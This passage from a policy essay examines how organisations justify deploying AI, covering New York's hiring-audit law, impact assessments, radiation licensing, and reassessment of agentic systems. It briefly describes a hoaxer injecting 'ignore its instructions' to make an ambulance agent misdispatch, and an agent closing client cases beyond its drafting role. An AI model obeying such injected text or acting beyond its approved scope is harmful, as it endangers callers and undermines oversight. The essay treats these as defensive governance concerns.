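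State auditors later found one reason for the shortage of complaints when they called the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring tools: 75% of their test calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the public audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state auditors judged enforcement "ineffective" in their December 2025 audit. Nelson Mullins' *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the city's technology office could have helped the department decide which tools the law covered, but the department did not consistently ask.

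The department agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations. Under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, it also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and is taking a more aggressive approach to enforcement in general, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). Better enforcement would test the law more fairly, since the first two years mostly show how deployers behave when they expect nobody to check. But inspectors still couldn't demand an audit from an employer whose recruiters give the software's score slightly less weight than the interview.

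Lawmakers elsewhere have not copied New York's audit. According to Nelson Mullins, a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows from New York's framework, but it requires employers to give notices and leaves bias testing to their discretion.

### Data protection assessments and a classroom test

The quality of data protection impact assessments should be a better guide, because European and British organisations have had to write them since 2018. But the law doesn't require organisations to publish them, so researchers can't easily grade a representative sample. Outsiders learn about them mainly from disputes, which tend to expose the worst cases.

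Some organisations have skipped the assessment when they were in a hurry. The British government admitted in July 2020 that it had launched England's Test and Trace programme, which collected the contacts of people with Covid-19, without completing one. South Wales Police did write an assessment for its facial recognition cameras. In a lawsuit over the cameras, the Divisional Court accepted the assessment, but the Court of Appeal found it deficient because the police had assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life, and so had not properly assessed the risks to the people whose faces they scanned.

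A small classroom study looked more directly at how a form affects the people who fill it in. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) divided 38 university students into teams and assigned each student the role of machine learning scientist, product manager or user representative. Each team had 80 minutes to assess an imaginary AI product that could hold a realistic video conversation, using one of three real forms from the Canadian government, a council of US federal technology officials or Microsoft. Half the teams assessed a version that interviewed job applicants, and the rest assessed one that users could adapt to any purpose.

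Before and after the exercise, the students chose the value they thought the developers most urgently needed to address, such as fairness or safety. Half of them changed their choice. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and their excitement fell slightly. Some named problems nobody had listed beforehand, including job losses and the need for an audit trail. More also suggested specific remedies, such as a way to check whether a recording was real.

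The forms influenced what the students noticed. Five students who used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping among their main concerns afterwards, and nobody else did. Several who used the American form, the only one of the three with a question about children, began to worry about them. This makes the omissions described in earlier sections more serious, because people completing a form that never mentions assisted staff as an alternative may not think of them.

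The study can't show that a form would change a real decision. The students had no budget or contract to protect. Every team completed a form, so 80 minutes of discussion without one might have changed just as many minds. Johnson and Heidari did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, and they describe their results as preliminary. After using the Canadian form, which calculates a risk score, one student wanted to see "what alternative choices would result in a lower score", and people with more at stake might do the same.

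### What has stopped systems

In *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), Redden, Brand, Sander and Warne of Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab examined why public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled 61 automated systems. Many agencies had decided for themselves that a system didn't work well enough to be worth keeping. Others acted after lawsuits, protests, press investigations or critical official reviews, often in combination.

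The London borough of Hackney tried software meant to identify families who needed help from social services, then dropped it because it had not produced the expected benefits. In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between catching fraud and protecting privacy. Also in 2020, the British Home Office gave up a tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, after campaigners took it to court.

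In all three cases, the decisive evidence or argument came after officials had begun using the system. This suggests that a justification written before launch is less likely to stop a system than poor results or a determined opponent. But the sample can't settle the question, because researchers can find a cancelled system only if someone outside the agency has heard of it. The sample would not include a council that started an assessment, found that its data were too poor to use and dropped the idea.

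A written justification that doesn't change its author's mind may still give outsiders the evidence to change it later. Campaigners and journalists need to know that a system exists and what it is meant to achieve before they can show that it has failed. If Hackney had published a target for the number of families its software would help, residents could have compared the target with the outcome.

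### How a justification becomes paperwork

Writing the reasons too late is probably the hardest failure to detect, because the document looks the same no matter when someone writes it. Tetlock's third group shows why the timing matters. Asking very early causes a different problem. Johnson and Heidari gave their students a single paragraph about each product, as a team might have when it first discusses an idea, and many students said they didn't know enough to answer. A better rule would have deployers describe the problem and list the alternatives before they meet any suppliers, then add test results before launch. They should not be able to rewrite their first answers to fit those results.

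Deployers can also avoid the duty by deciding that it doesn't cover them, as American agencies could by relabelling AI systems as not high-impact. In New York, two employers could use identical software, and only the one whose recruiters gave the score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Wright and colleagues found that some companies stretched the definition further, with notices stating that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, which isn't enough to escape the law. City agencies have similar freedom with their own systems, since New York relies on them to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). If deployers had to publish a short reason for each exclusion, honest ones would have little extra work, and inspectors would have a list of claims to check.

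Copied text is easier to spot. Canada's employment department answered six questions with the same paragraph. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses of one vendor's tools. This may well have been legal, because the law lets employers pool their data. But pooled results don't show how the software treats applicants at any one company, which may set its own passing score. At least one other audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores will treat every group about equally, whatever the real software does. Language models will make copying harder to detect, since a deployer can now have the same empty answer reworded for every question.

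Many assessments leave out some of the people they are supposed to protect. In 83% of the New York audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. This can hide a serious disparity. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so that the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. If another 50 women applied without stating their sex and the tool selected ten of them, the true ratio would be about 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might fall below 0.8 if all the missing people belonged to one group. They considered that assumption unrealistic, but under a milder one the figure was 28%.

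Applicants could hardly correct the record themselves. The trained students in the 2024 study often failed to find an audit after clicking through an average of 19 pages, and none of the reports they found explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The ski resort's opponents had much more influence, because they saw a draft before the Forest Service decided and the final statement had to take account of their objections. An ambulance service could likewise show its draft to patient groups and print their estimate of the risk beside its own.

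### The changes that leave no record

The best argument for these duties is that much of their benefit should be invisible, because a manager who knows that a weak proposal will look bad in writing may fix it first or never make it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The city's law had changed that decision without producing an audit, a fine or a complaint. The change may not have made hiring fairer. The employer might only have wanted to avoid the cost of an audit, and nobody has to publish the biases of the recruiters who took over.

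The effect of requiring a written justification is hard to measure. Researchers can't interview the managers of projects that never existed, and they rarely have a comparison group that didn't have to write a justification. Careful organisations may also write better assessments and build better systems, so finding the two together doesn't show that the assessments improved the systems. Ruple and Capone could measure a change only because environmental law preserves both the company's first proposal and the agency's final decision.

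AI rules could create the same kind of record with little extra work. Canadian departments already complete their questionnaire twice, though they publish only the second version. If the Treasury Board Secretariat gave researchers both versions, they could count how often a department narrowed a system's role, added a human check or switched designs. A government introducing a new duty could also apply it first to half of its agencies, chosen at random, and see whether they launched different systems from the rest.

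Without such a record, even a successful assessment can look like box-ticking. Suppose the ambulance service first plans to let its agent handle every call. While completing the form, a manager realises that nobody has tested the agent on people who speak little English. The agent does badly when tested, so the service decides to send those calls to human handlers. The published form then describes a sensible system with modest risks, and a reader who never saw the first draft would conclude that the assessment had changed nothing.

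## Does it change more when an outside body can say no?

In Britain, nobody may use radiation in a new way until a government minister has decided that its benefits outweigh the harm to people's health. An applicant who gives poor reasons can't go ahead, whereas a Canadian department can launch an automated system even if its reasons for automating are poor.

### Radiation: forbidden until justified

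The principle comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an expert body whose recommendations shape radiation law in many countries. X-rays and radioactive materials can cause cancer, so a new use must do enough good to make up for the exposure. EU law includes this principle in its radiation safety standards. Ireland's healthcare regulator, HIQA, must justify a new medical use of radiation before hospitals generally adopt it (HIQA, 2023).

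Britain's rules date from 2004 and cover practices ranging from nuclear power to airport scanners. Under the UK government's guidance, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019), the applicant must describe the benefits and harms, including economic effects and radioactive waste. The minister who decides must be "functionally separate" from anyone who promotes or uses the practice, so an energy minister who wants more reactors can't approve one. The minister consults safety, health and environmental regulators, then publishes the reasons for approving or refusing. Anyone who goes ahead without approval can be ordered to stop, and ignoring the order is a crime.

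One feature that matters for AI is that the government decides whether a practice is new. American agencies could avoid safeguards by relabelling their own AI systems, but a company that wants to call its scanner an existing practice can ask the government for a ruling. If the company wrongly assumes that the scanner qualifies, it risks an order to stop.

Applicants also don't have to compare their practice with alternatives. A reactor has to do more good than harm, but it doesn't have to be better than a wind farm. An ambulance service would pass this test easily, because an agent that sends ambulances to most heart attacks does far more good than harm, even if the call handlers it replaced would have caught more of them. Anyone may later ask the government to review an old practice, though, when important new evidence appears about another way to achieve the same aim.

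### A reactor, a gas meter and a lorry cab

In July 2024 the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for approval of a small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce, and it sent more information in January and May 2025. A public consultation that autumn drew 50 responses, 40 of them from individuals. The UK environment secretary approved the design in March 2026. *The Secretary of State’s decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification* gives the reasons chapter by chapter: large climate and economic benefits, very limited harm to health, and waste that the industry can manage safely.

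The government had said it expected to consult the public again on the proposed decision. It dropped the plan because the evidence was so strong that another consultation "would not serve a useful purpose". That saved time, but critics had no chance to answer the minister's reasoning before it became final. The same document refers to the prime minister's wish for more efficient nuclear regulation. The environment secretary was outside the energy department but belonged to a cabinet that wanted the reactor.

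Britain also publishes a list of applications, which makes it possible to see how often they fail. These are the 26 entries in the UK government's *Justification Application Centre Register* from December 2004 to April 2024:

| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Justified | 4 |
| Not justified | 1 |
| Withdrawn by the applicant | 7 |
| Ruled an existing practice, so allowed to continue | 7 |
| Ruled not to be an existing practice, so forbidden without full approval | 4 |
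| No decision recorded | 3 |

In January 2013, the UK government refused a plan to put a radioactive source inside household gas meters to measure the flow, according to its *Justification Decision on an application for the use of an ionising source* (2013). Including the Rolls-Royce reactor, there have been five approvals and one refusal in more than 20 years.

Those six decisions leave out much of what the rules did. According to the UK government's *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation application register*, two companies asked in 2009 whether they could X-ray vehicles with people inside. The government ruled in March 2010 that this was not an existing practice, so the companies needed full approval, and neither appears in the register again. In December 2025 the government added to the register an application from the Home Office to scan lorry cabs at ports with the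 driver inside. Nobody seems to have sought full approval for such scans in the intervening 15 years, though no minister had ever formally refused it.

Withdrawals are harder to interpret, because a practice may go ahead even after the application for it is withdrawn. The prison service withdrew a 2010 application to X-ray prisoners for smuggled goods. In March 2016, at the request of the agency that ran prisons, the Ministry of Justice ruled that using body scanners to find concealed items was an existing practice and so needed no full approval. A separate procedure for scanning people began in 2018. The UK government's *Applications and approvals made under regulation 21E of JoPIIRR* lists five applications under this procedure between 2018 and 2021, all of them approved. The first two arrived on 21 March 2018, one from the prison service, which wanted to keep using its scanners, and one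 from Border Force. The prison service belongs to the Ministry of Justice and Border Force to the Home Office, so each ministry ruled on the other's application, and both gave approval eight days later.

The approval that most resembles a dispute about AI concerned asylum seekers. In June 2022 the Home Office applied to use X-rays to help estimate the age of people who said they were children. Andrew Rowland, of the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, said the method could be "widely inaccurate", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Use of x-rays in asylum age assessments “inaccurate” and “unethical”, experts warn*. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a refugee charity, argued in its *House of Lords briefing on draft Justification Decision (Scientific Age Imaging) Regulations* (2023) that the government had not sufficiently justified it. The Ministry of Justice approved the X-rays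 in January 2024. Parliament had already passed an act allowing scientific age assessment, so the ministry would have needed unusual independence to block another department's plan.

### Animal experiments and the missing question

Animal research licensing addresses a question that radiation law leaves out. The EU's 2010 directive on animals in science and similar British law require researchers to get approval for a project before it starts. The reviewer weighs the expected suffering against the expected benefit. Researchers must also use a method without live animals wherever a scientifically satisfactory one exists. Otherwise, they must use as few animals as the science allows and cause them as little pain as possible.

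Suppose a laboratory wants to use animals to test whether a chemical irritates skin. The reviewer has to refuse if an accepted test on laboratory-grown skin tissue would answer the question, even if the benefits of the animal test would outweigh the harm. An AI law could treat automation the same way. Before letting the agent decide alone, the ambulance service would have to show that assisted call handlers could not achieve what it wanted. On the invented figures, it would be unable to show this.

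The weakness is that the applicant usually knows the alternatives better than the reviewer. A researcher who has used mice for 20 years may not look very hard for a replacement, and an inspector can't know every new method in every field. An ambulance service that had already chosen a supplier would also be tempted not to look hard for alternatives.

Outright refusals of applications for animal research are rare in Britain. The laboratory's own ethics committee usually comments on an application before it reaches the Home Office. Home Office inspectors can then send it back with questions, and the researcher may reduce the number of animals, add pain relief or drop an experiment. The statistics count the revised project as an approval.

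A strict system and a useless one can both have a low refusal rate. Imagine two regulators that each decide 50 applications and refuse one, or 2%. The first also deters 30 other applicants, persuades 20 more to withdraw, and requires changes to half of the projects it approves. The second approves every application unchanged except one, which it refuses because a signature is missing. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the first drafts, the reviewers' comments, and a list of withdrawals with reasons. Britain's radiation register lists withdrawals but doesn't give the reasons for them.

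### When councils vote on police technology

In some American cities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, the police and other departments need approval from the elected council before they use surveillance technology such as licence plate readers.

Councils generally approve what the police ask for, often with conditions. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors let police watch live video from private security cameras if the owners agreed, but only for a 15-month trial. In 2023 San Diego's council approved cameras and license plate readers on streetlights after the city's privacy board had recommended against them.

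A public vote can nevertheless change a decision quickly. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police robots use deadly force in extreme emergencies, under a California law that requires local politicians to approve the police's military equipment. After protests, the supervisors reversed the decision a week later. The law had required the police to publish their proposal, and the supervisors could act on the public's response because they had the power to refuse it. If the law had only required publication, the protesters would have had to persuade the police department.

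Reviewing surveillance technology can overwhelm a city. San Diego's 2022 ordinance required the council to review technology already in use as well as new purchases, and officials found hundreds of items to assess. The council narrowed the rules in 2024. The same year, San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for it. New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020, then in 2022 allowed it again for some serious crimes.

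These retreats are partly a democratic success, since voters who change their minds about crime should be able to change the rules. But they also make approval by elected officials an unreliable protection for unpopular people. Whether a facial recognition system misidentifies Black suspects too often is a technical question with a right answer, and a council that answers to frightened residents may be the wrong body to judge it. The council is better suited to deciding whether the city wants the cameras if they work.

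### Why deployers seldom ask a data protection authority

The EU's data protection law already gives regulators something like a power to refuse. Article 36 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to consult its national authority before processing personal data if its impact assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. The authority has eight weeks to give advice, or 14 in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing.

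Organisations seldom consult the authority because they have little incentive to. Each organisation assesses its own risk and safeguards. If the ambulance service writes that a supervisor can take over from the agent, it may conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable and never contact the authority. To trigger the duty to consult, it would have to admit that its plan is dangerous and that it doesn't know how to make it safe. Few managers would admit that to someone who could stop the project, and most would change the plan or the wording first.

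The radiation rules avoid this problem because they require a review of anything new, whatever the applicant thinks of the risk. A law could do the same for AI by requiring approval whenever an organisation first lets software make a listed kind of decision alone. EU countries could partly do this now, because Article 36 also lets them require advance authorisation for data processing in the public interest, including in public health and social protection. But the regulation itself has no such general requirement for high-risk processing, as Malgieri and Pasquale point out.

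### A public vote or a licence

Two proposals would give someone the power to refuse AI. In the second stage of the scheme in Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, an agency must publish its written justification and cannot use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has reviewed and approved that justification. City departments would follow the Cambridge model. Green argues that agencies and companies tend to ignore public concerns unless the public has real authority. For example, 62 civil society groups asked the European Commission to prohibit several uses of AI, but its draft law permitted most of them under the label "high-risk".

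For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a process like notice-and-comment, which American agencies use to make regulations. The agency announces its plan, takes comments, and explains how its final version responds to them. Courts often check whether it took the comments seriously. This would improve on a private form, but it is much weaker than a council vote because the agency still makes the decision. It therefore provides review but not the approval by "the public or a democratically accountable body" that Green calls for. It resembles the environmental reviews in the previous section, in which public comments seem to have improved projects although nobody outside the agency could veto a project on the merits.

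Under Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, companies would assess their own systems and have to apply to a regulator for a licence if they found a high risk. A high-risk system would remain unlawful until the company had shown the system to be secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The regulator would publish the company's justification or a summary of it. Licences could expire, and inspectors could check whether the company kept its promises.

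One of Malgieri and Pasquale's examples is a study of people using the search engine Bing. Months before some of them searched for information about Parkinson's disease, they had tended to move the mouse with a slight tremor that only software could detect. A doctor could use such a signal to offer an early diagnosis, but an insurer could also use it to refuse to cover the same person. Malgieri and Pasquale would license the doctor's use and forbid the insurer's. They might likewise allow facial recognition for finding terrorists but not for ticketing speeding drivers.

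### If the deployer had to apply

Those examples fit awkwardly with the rest of the scheme, which places the burden mainly on the companies that provide AI. A doctor and an insurer might use identical software for different purposes. A provider can promise to sell only to doctors, but it can't easily show what each clinic does with the result. Malgieri and Pasquale do extend the burden to "developers, vendors, and users" in their conclusion, but they don't work out how to divide it.

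The ambulance example suggests a division. The provider would supply the evidence that is the same for every customer, and the service would supply the rest:

| Requirement | What the provider could show | What the ambulance service would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | The software resists tampering | Calls still get through if its own network fails |
| Non-discriminatory | Error rates are similar across accents in test recordings | Error rates are similar among its own callers |
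| Accurate | The agent recognises most emergencies in recorded calls | It misses fewer than the service's handlers do |
| Appropriate | The software is designed for emergency calls | The agent should decide alone instead of advising a handler |
| Correctable | A person can override it | Enough trained staff are on shift to do so |

The fourth row covers most of the decision to replace people, and licensing the provider would barely affect it. If only providers needed a licence, a service could buy a licensed agent, dismiss its handlers and truthfully say it had used approved software.

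Radiation law already works on more than one level. The environment secretary approved a type of reactor, but anyone who builds one must still get planning permission, environmental permits and a licence for the site. In medicine, even when a type of scan has general approval, a clinician must justify each patient's exposure. An AI law could similarly license triage agents in general and then require each ambulance service to justify its own use of them.

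The drawback of licensing deployers as well as providers is that the regulator would have many more applications to read. One company might sell the same agent to 200 services, which would mean 201 applications instead of one. Deployers' applications would need to be short and focus on what only the deployer knows.

### Overload, capture and delay

A reviewer who spends ten working days on an application can finish about 22 a year. If 1,000 organisations applied each year, the regulator would need about 45 reviewers who understood both AI and the work it was replacing, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it regulates. An overloaded reviewer must either approve applications without reading them properly or let them wait.

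Malgieri and Pasquale would apply the rules first to the largest companies' most troubling practices, such as systems that affect more than a million people, and extend them gradually. They would also charge for licences, as America's Food and Drug Administration charges companies that apply to sell medicines. The fees would pay for more reviewers, but a regulator funded by application fees may come to see applicants as customers. Charging the same fee for a refusal as for an approval would reduce that risk, as would passing the money through the general budget.

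Malgieri and Pasquale concede that more work is needed on the grounds for refusing a licence and on the resources a regulator would require. Those are large gaps. "Appropriate" could mean almost anything, and a reviewer with no clear reason to refuse will probably approve. British radiation guidance also warns that comparing benefits and harms will usually be subjective. Requiring a comparison with named alternatives would make the judgment less subjective, because a reviewer can check whether the service missed fewer emergencies with an agent alone or with staff assisted by one.

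The British radiation decisions point to a danger besides the familiar one of capture by industry. The Home Office, the Ministry of Justice and the environment department are separate bodies, but their ministers belong to one government with one set of policies. A public agency's AI plans would face the same problem if another ministry reviewed them. An independent regulator would be harder to pressure, and so would a government that had to answer requests from outsiders. Britain's rules let anyone ask for a review of an existing practice. Greenpeace used them in 2006 to challenge the transport of spent nuclear fuel, and ten months later the government ruled that it was an existing practice. The trains continued, but the government's decision was now on the public record.

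The British government now wants to simplify the process for reactors. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), an independent review it commissioned concluded that the existing system was "failing" and that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. The review proposed, among other things, a law that would treat a reactor as justified once it had planning permission, a site licence or a certain stage of design approval. Truman reports in *Rolls‑Royce SMR receives positive justification decision* that the government agreed with the aim and plans a single application covering all light-water reactors, the most common kind.

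Campaigners object that justification exists to test the benefits that supporters of nuclear power take for granted, as Stop Sizewell C's *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) argued before the review reported. This is a good reply to the idea of treating reactors as justified because they have planning permission, since planners ask a different question. It is less persuasive against allowing a single application to cover similar reactors. The Rolls-Royce decision took 20 months, and it is hard to believe that a fourth or fifth design of the same general type needed to start from nothing.

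Delaying a good AI agent can also harm people, as in the example of the 24 emergencies missed during a six-month review. A deadline would help. The EU's directive on animal research allows 40 working days for a decision on a complete application, with an extension for complex projects. Lawmakers would then have to decide what happens when the reviewer is late. When reviewers are overloaded, automatic approval would let unexamined systems through, while automatic refusal would block good ones. A sensible compromise would be to allow a small trial after the deadline, with the present staff still deciding each case.

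British guidance advises radiation applicants to apply as early as practicable, before they have spent significant money. An ambulance service that applied before signing a contract would lose less from a refusal, and reviewers would find it easier to refuse than if the control room were already finished.

### An advantage for large firms?

A hospital group with a legal department can fill in a long application more easily than a village clinic, and a large AI company can afford a licence that would bankrupt a start-up. Strict licensing could therefore leave deployers with only a few expensive suppliers.

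The nuclear industry's solution is to apply together. *Regulatory justification for Rolls‑Royce SMR*, from World Nuclear News, explains that British approval covers a type of practice rather than a company, so anyone can rely on it. That is why a trade body made the application. Twenty small ambulance services could likewise test one agent together, then each add a few pages about their own staff and callers. The government also charges no fee for radiation applications, which helps small applicants.

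Exempting small companies would be simpler but riskier. Malgieri and Pasquale point out that a start-up can make software that scores students or classifies people by physical traits, and its mistakes can be as harmful as a large company's. They would give small firms lighter duties instead of none. The number of people affected is a better guide to a deployer's duties than the number of employees, and the seriousness of an error is better still, since a missed heart attack is as deadly at a small rural ambulance service as at a large one.

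### Letting deployers go ahead and making them pay

Many critics of licensing would rather let organisations use AI, watch the results and make them pay for the harm they cause. Their best argument is that a reviewer has only test results and predictions before launch, while a year later everyone can see what happened to real callers. An organisation that expects to pay for its mistakes also has a reason to look for dangers that aren't on any form. Officials don't have to guess which systems will turn out well, and useful systems start helping people at once.

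Malgieri and Pasquale answer that some harms are too serious for compensation to repair, and that big companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business. They also describe how a regulator that acts late may have to choose between leaving a harmful system running and taking it away from people who depend on it. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but some users had come to depend on the systems and suffered when they lost them. The choice would be much worse for a regulator deciding whether to make an ambulance service switch off its agent after the call handlers had left.

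Lawsuits also depend on victims knowing they were wronged. Someone who receives a false debt notice from a welfare agency can see that something is wrong. A family whose father died waiting for an ambulance may never learn that software delayed it, and if they did, they would have to prove that he would have lived had it come sooner. The European Parliament considered an AI liability directive that would have made such claims easier by presuming that the organisation using the AI was at fault unless it showed otherwise, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

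Liability can also discourage deployers from using a safer agent. In the invented example, staff miss 160 emergencies a year and the agent misses 100. Suppose courts compensate every family harmed by the agent, because software that misses a heart attack looks defective, but excuse most of the staff's misses as understandable human errors. The service would then save money by keeping its staff, even though they would miss 60 more emergencies a year. To avoid this, courts would have to compare the agent with what the service would otherwise have done, which would require figures from before the launch.

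For that reason Malgieri and Pasquale want licensing as well as liability, and the two support each other. A service that had tested its agent against assisted staff and given a reviewer the results would have a strong defence if it had chosen the better arrangement. If it had hidden a bad result, the family's lawyer would seek the application as evidence against it.

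## Can a justification keep up with AI agents whose tasks and models change?

An approval covers the agent the ambulance service described when it applied. A year later, the agent may have new tools and a different model, and the call handlers responsible for checking its work may have stopped doing so. The service's written reasons would then be about a system it no longer uses.

### Why agents outgrow their assessments

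Most impact assessments describe a stable system that makes one kind of decision. That suits software that sorts visa applications, but agents have open-ended tasks. An agent that takes emergency calls might look up an address, cancel a duplicate ambulance or tell a caller how to stop bleeding, and the service can't list every such choice in advance. The same difficulty arises under data protection law, which requires organisations to state a specific purpose for using personal data. Agents do so many things that the limits of that use become hard to define, according to *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from France's AI council (CIANum) and its data protection authority (CNIL).

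An agent's tools can also have effects that nobody planned. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, gives the example of an agent meant only to draft replies to clients. In some ticketing software, certain replies automatically mark a case as closed. During a busy period, the agent starts closing cases, and some clients receive incomplete service. An assessment that described the agent as a drafting tool would not have covered this harm, even though the description matched the agent's design.

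The company that supplies an ambulance service's model can replace it, and the agent may then treat the same caller differently even though the service has changed nothing. Agents that pass work to one another may also pass on mistakes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how one invented inventory figure could lead later steps in a supply chain to order far too much or too little. In an ambulance service, one agent might question the caller, another judge the urgency and another choose the vehicle. If the first left out the caller's chest pain, the others could work perfectly and still send help too late.

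Changes in how staff use an agent are the hardest to notice. Canada's guide uses the term *automation drift* for when a system's behaviour, or the way people use it, gradually moves away from what the organisation approved. Employees under pressure may start to treat an agent's recommendations as decisions, so that software replaces their judgment without anyone having decided that it should.

### From note-taker to dispatcher

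Suppose the ambulance service were a Canadian federal department and introduced its agent in small steps. The table shows when Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making would require a new assessment, according to the Government of Canada's guide to the directive's scope. It also shows when Singapore's advisory framework would suggest a review.

| Month | What changes | New assessment under Canada's directive? | Review under Singapore's framework? |
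|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent summarises each call, and a handler decides how urgent it is | Yes, even for a pilot | Yes |
| 4 | The agent also recommends an urgency level | Yes, because its function has grown | Yes |
| 6 | The agent can read patients' medical records | Only if this upgrades its capabilities or functioning | Yes |
| 8 | The vendor replaces the model | Only if this significantly affects its capabilities or functioning | Yes |
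| 10 | Handlers accept almost every recommendation | No | Not clearly, though this is a warning sign |
| 12 | The service leaves eight handlers' posts empty | No | Possibly, as a change in the business |
| 15 | The agent sends ambulances alone at night | Yes | Yes |

The agent has largely replaced the handlers' judgment by month 10, but the directive doesn't ask for new reasons until month 15.

IMDA suggests tracking how often staff override an agent and how long they take to review its work. A low override rate could mean that the agent is nearly always right or that staff have stopped checking it carefully. Suppose the handlers changed 60 of every 1,000 recommendations in month 4 and only 5 by month 10. To find out why, the service could ask experienced staff to classify a random sample of calls by hand, a check that Canada's guide also recommends. If the sample showed that the agent was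 wrong on 40 of every 1,000 calls, the handlers would be letting at least 35 of those errors through.

By month 15, the comparison with human handlers has also become unfair. They missed 8% of emergencies when they worked alone, but after nearly a year of accepting recommendations they might miss 10%. The agent's 5% miss rate would then look even better, although relying on the agent caused the handlers' decline. The service should measure its staff before month 1 and use that figure as the baseline for every later assessment. Lawmakers could add triggers that don't depend on the software, such as a sharp fall in overrides or in the number of trained handlers.

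### Does Canada's definition reach agents?

Canada's directive covers systems that assist or replace human judgment in a decision about someone, which includes many AI agents. The Government of Canada lists generative AI among the technologies the directive can cover, and its examples include a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. The directive also covers systems that make only one decision in a series, so deployers can't avoid it by leaving the final step to a person.

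The definition is harder to apply to an agent that mixes clerical work with judgment. Checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field is clerical, so the directive doesn't cover it. But the same agent might also decide which gaps are serious enough to delay the application, which takes judgment. A department that thought of the agent as a form-checker would overlook that decision, which is the part that matters to the applicant. The definition is even harder to apply to the agent that closes cases by accident, because the department never meant it to decide anything.

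The rule on updates is also open to interpretation. Retraining a model does not trigger a new assessment unless it significantly affects what the system can do or how it works. When a vendor replaces a language model, the department often can't know whether the replacement has had such an effect until it tests the agent again. The 2026 guide tells departments to reassess an agent when its tools, data sources, permissions, scope or legal framework change. The list omits model updates, although the guide warns that quality can decline as configurations change and recommends spot checks.

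In the same guide, the Government of Canada asks departments whether an agent is "the best way to address the problem", which is close to asking them to justify using one. It says departments should consider agents only when they have defined the intended outcome, the limits on the agent's decisions and who is accountable, and can test and monitor the risks. In many cases it would limit agents to narrow internal tasks and have public servants make the final decisions. This is good advice, but the guide doesn't require departments to publish their answers. The public still depends on the older questionnaire for published answers.

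### What other authorities ask before an agent acts alone

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, comes closer to demanding reasons. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) requires an organisation to choose how much autonomy an agent has for each use of personal data, and that choice must be "properly justified, evidence-based, and documented". An organisation that adds an agent to existing work must also reassess the risks and review any existing data protection impact assessment. The authority warns against both uncritical acceptance and "irrational rejection" of agents. But its guidance is about personal data, so an ambulance service could justify what an agent does with callers' details without showing that it identifies more heart attacks than the handlers do.

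AEPD also recommends a quick security check called the Rule of 2. An unsupervised agent should do at most two of three things: process material from untrusted sources, have access to sensitive information, and take actions automatically. The ambulance agent would do all three, because anyone can call it, it hears medical details and it sends ambulances. A hoaxer might tell it to ignore its instructions and send every ambulance to one address. Under the rule, the service would have to give up one of the three, most likely by having a person approve each dispatch. This may be too strict for emergencies, where people can also die waiting for approval, and AEPD presents the rule only as a starting point. But an inspector can apply it without understanding how the model works.

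French officials noted that the EU's AI Act has no rules specifically for agents. CIANum and CNIL suggest mandatory human approval for the most critical decisions and an emergency stop button for users. Human approval would achieve little if the approvers behaved like the handlers in month 10. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, which agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain and New Zealand also signed, treats adopting agents as a security problem.

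Singapore's framework has the most practical detail. IMDA advises organisations to weigh an agent's benefits against its risks, including how serious its errors would be and whether anyone could undo them. It accepts that software with fixed steps suits some tasks better. For high-risk actions, an organisation can make the human reviewer write a reason before approving or rejecting what the agent proposes. That would slow down a handler who approves everything, though a handler with callers waiting might start pasting in the same reason each time. The organisation decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. IMDA does not ask it to compare the agent with its staff, so the ambulance service could follow every recommendation without learning whether assisted handlers would do better.

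### When a team of agents is less careful than one

A good case for using one agent may not hold for several copies of it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked both single agents and teams of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

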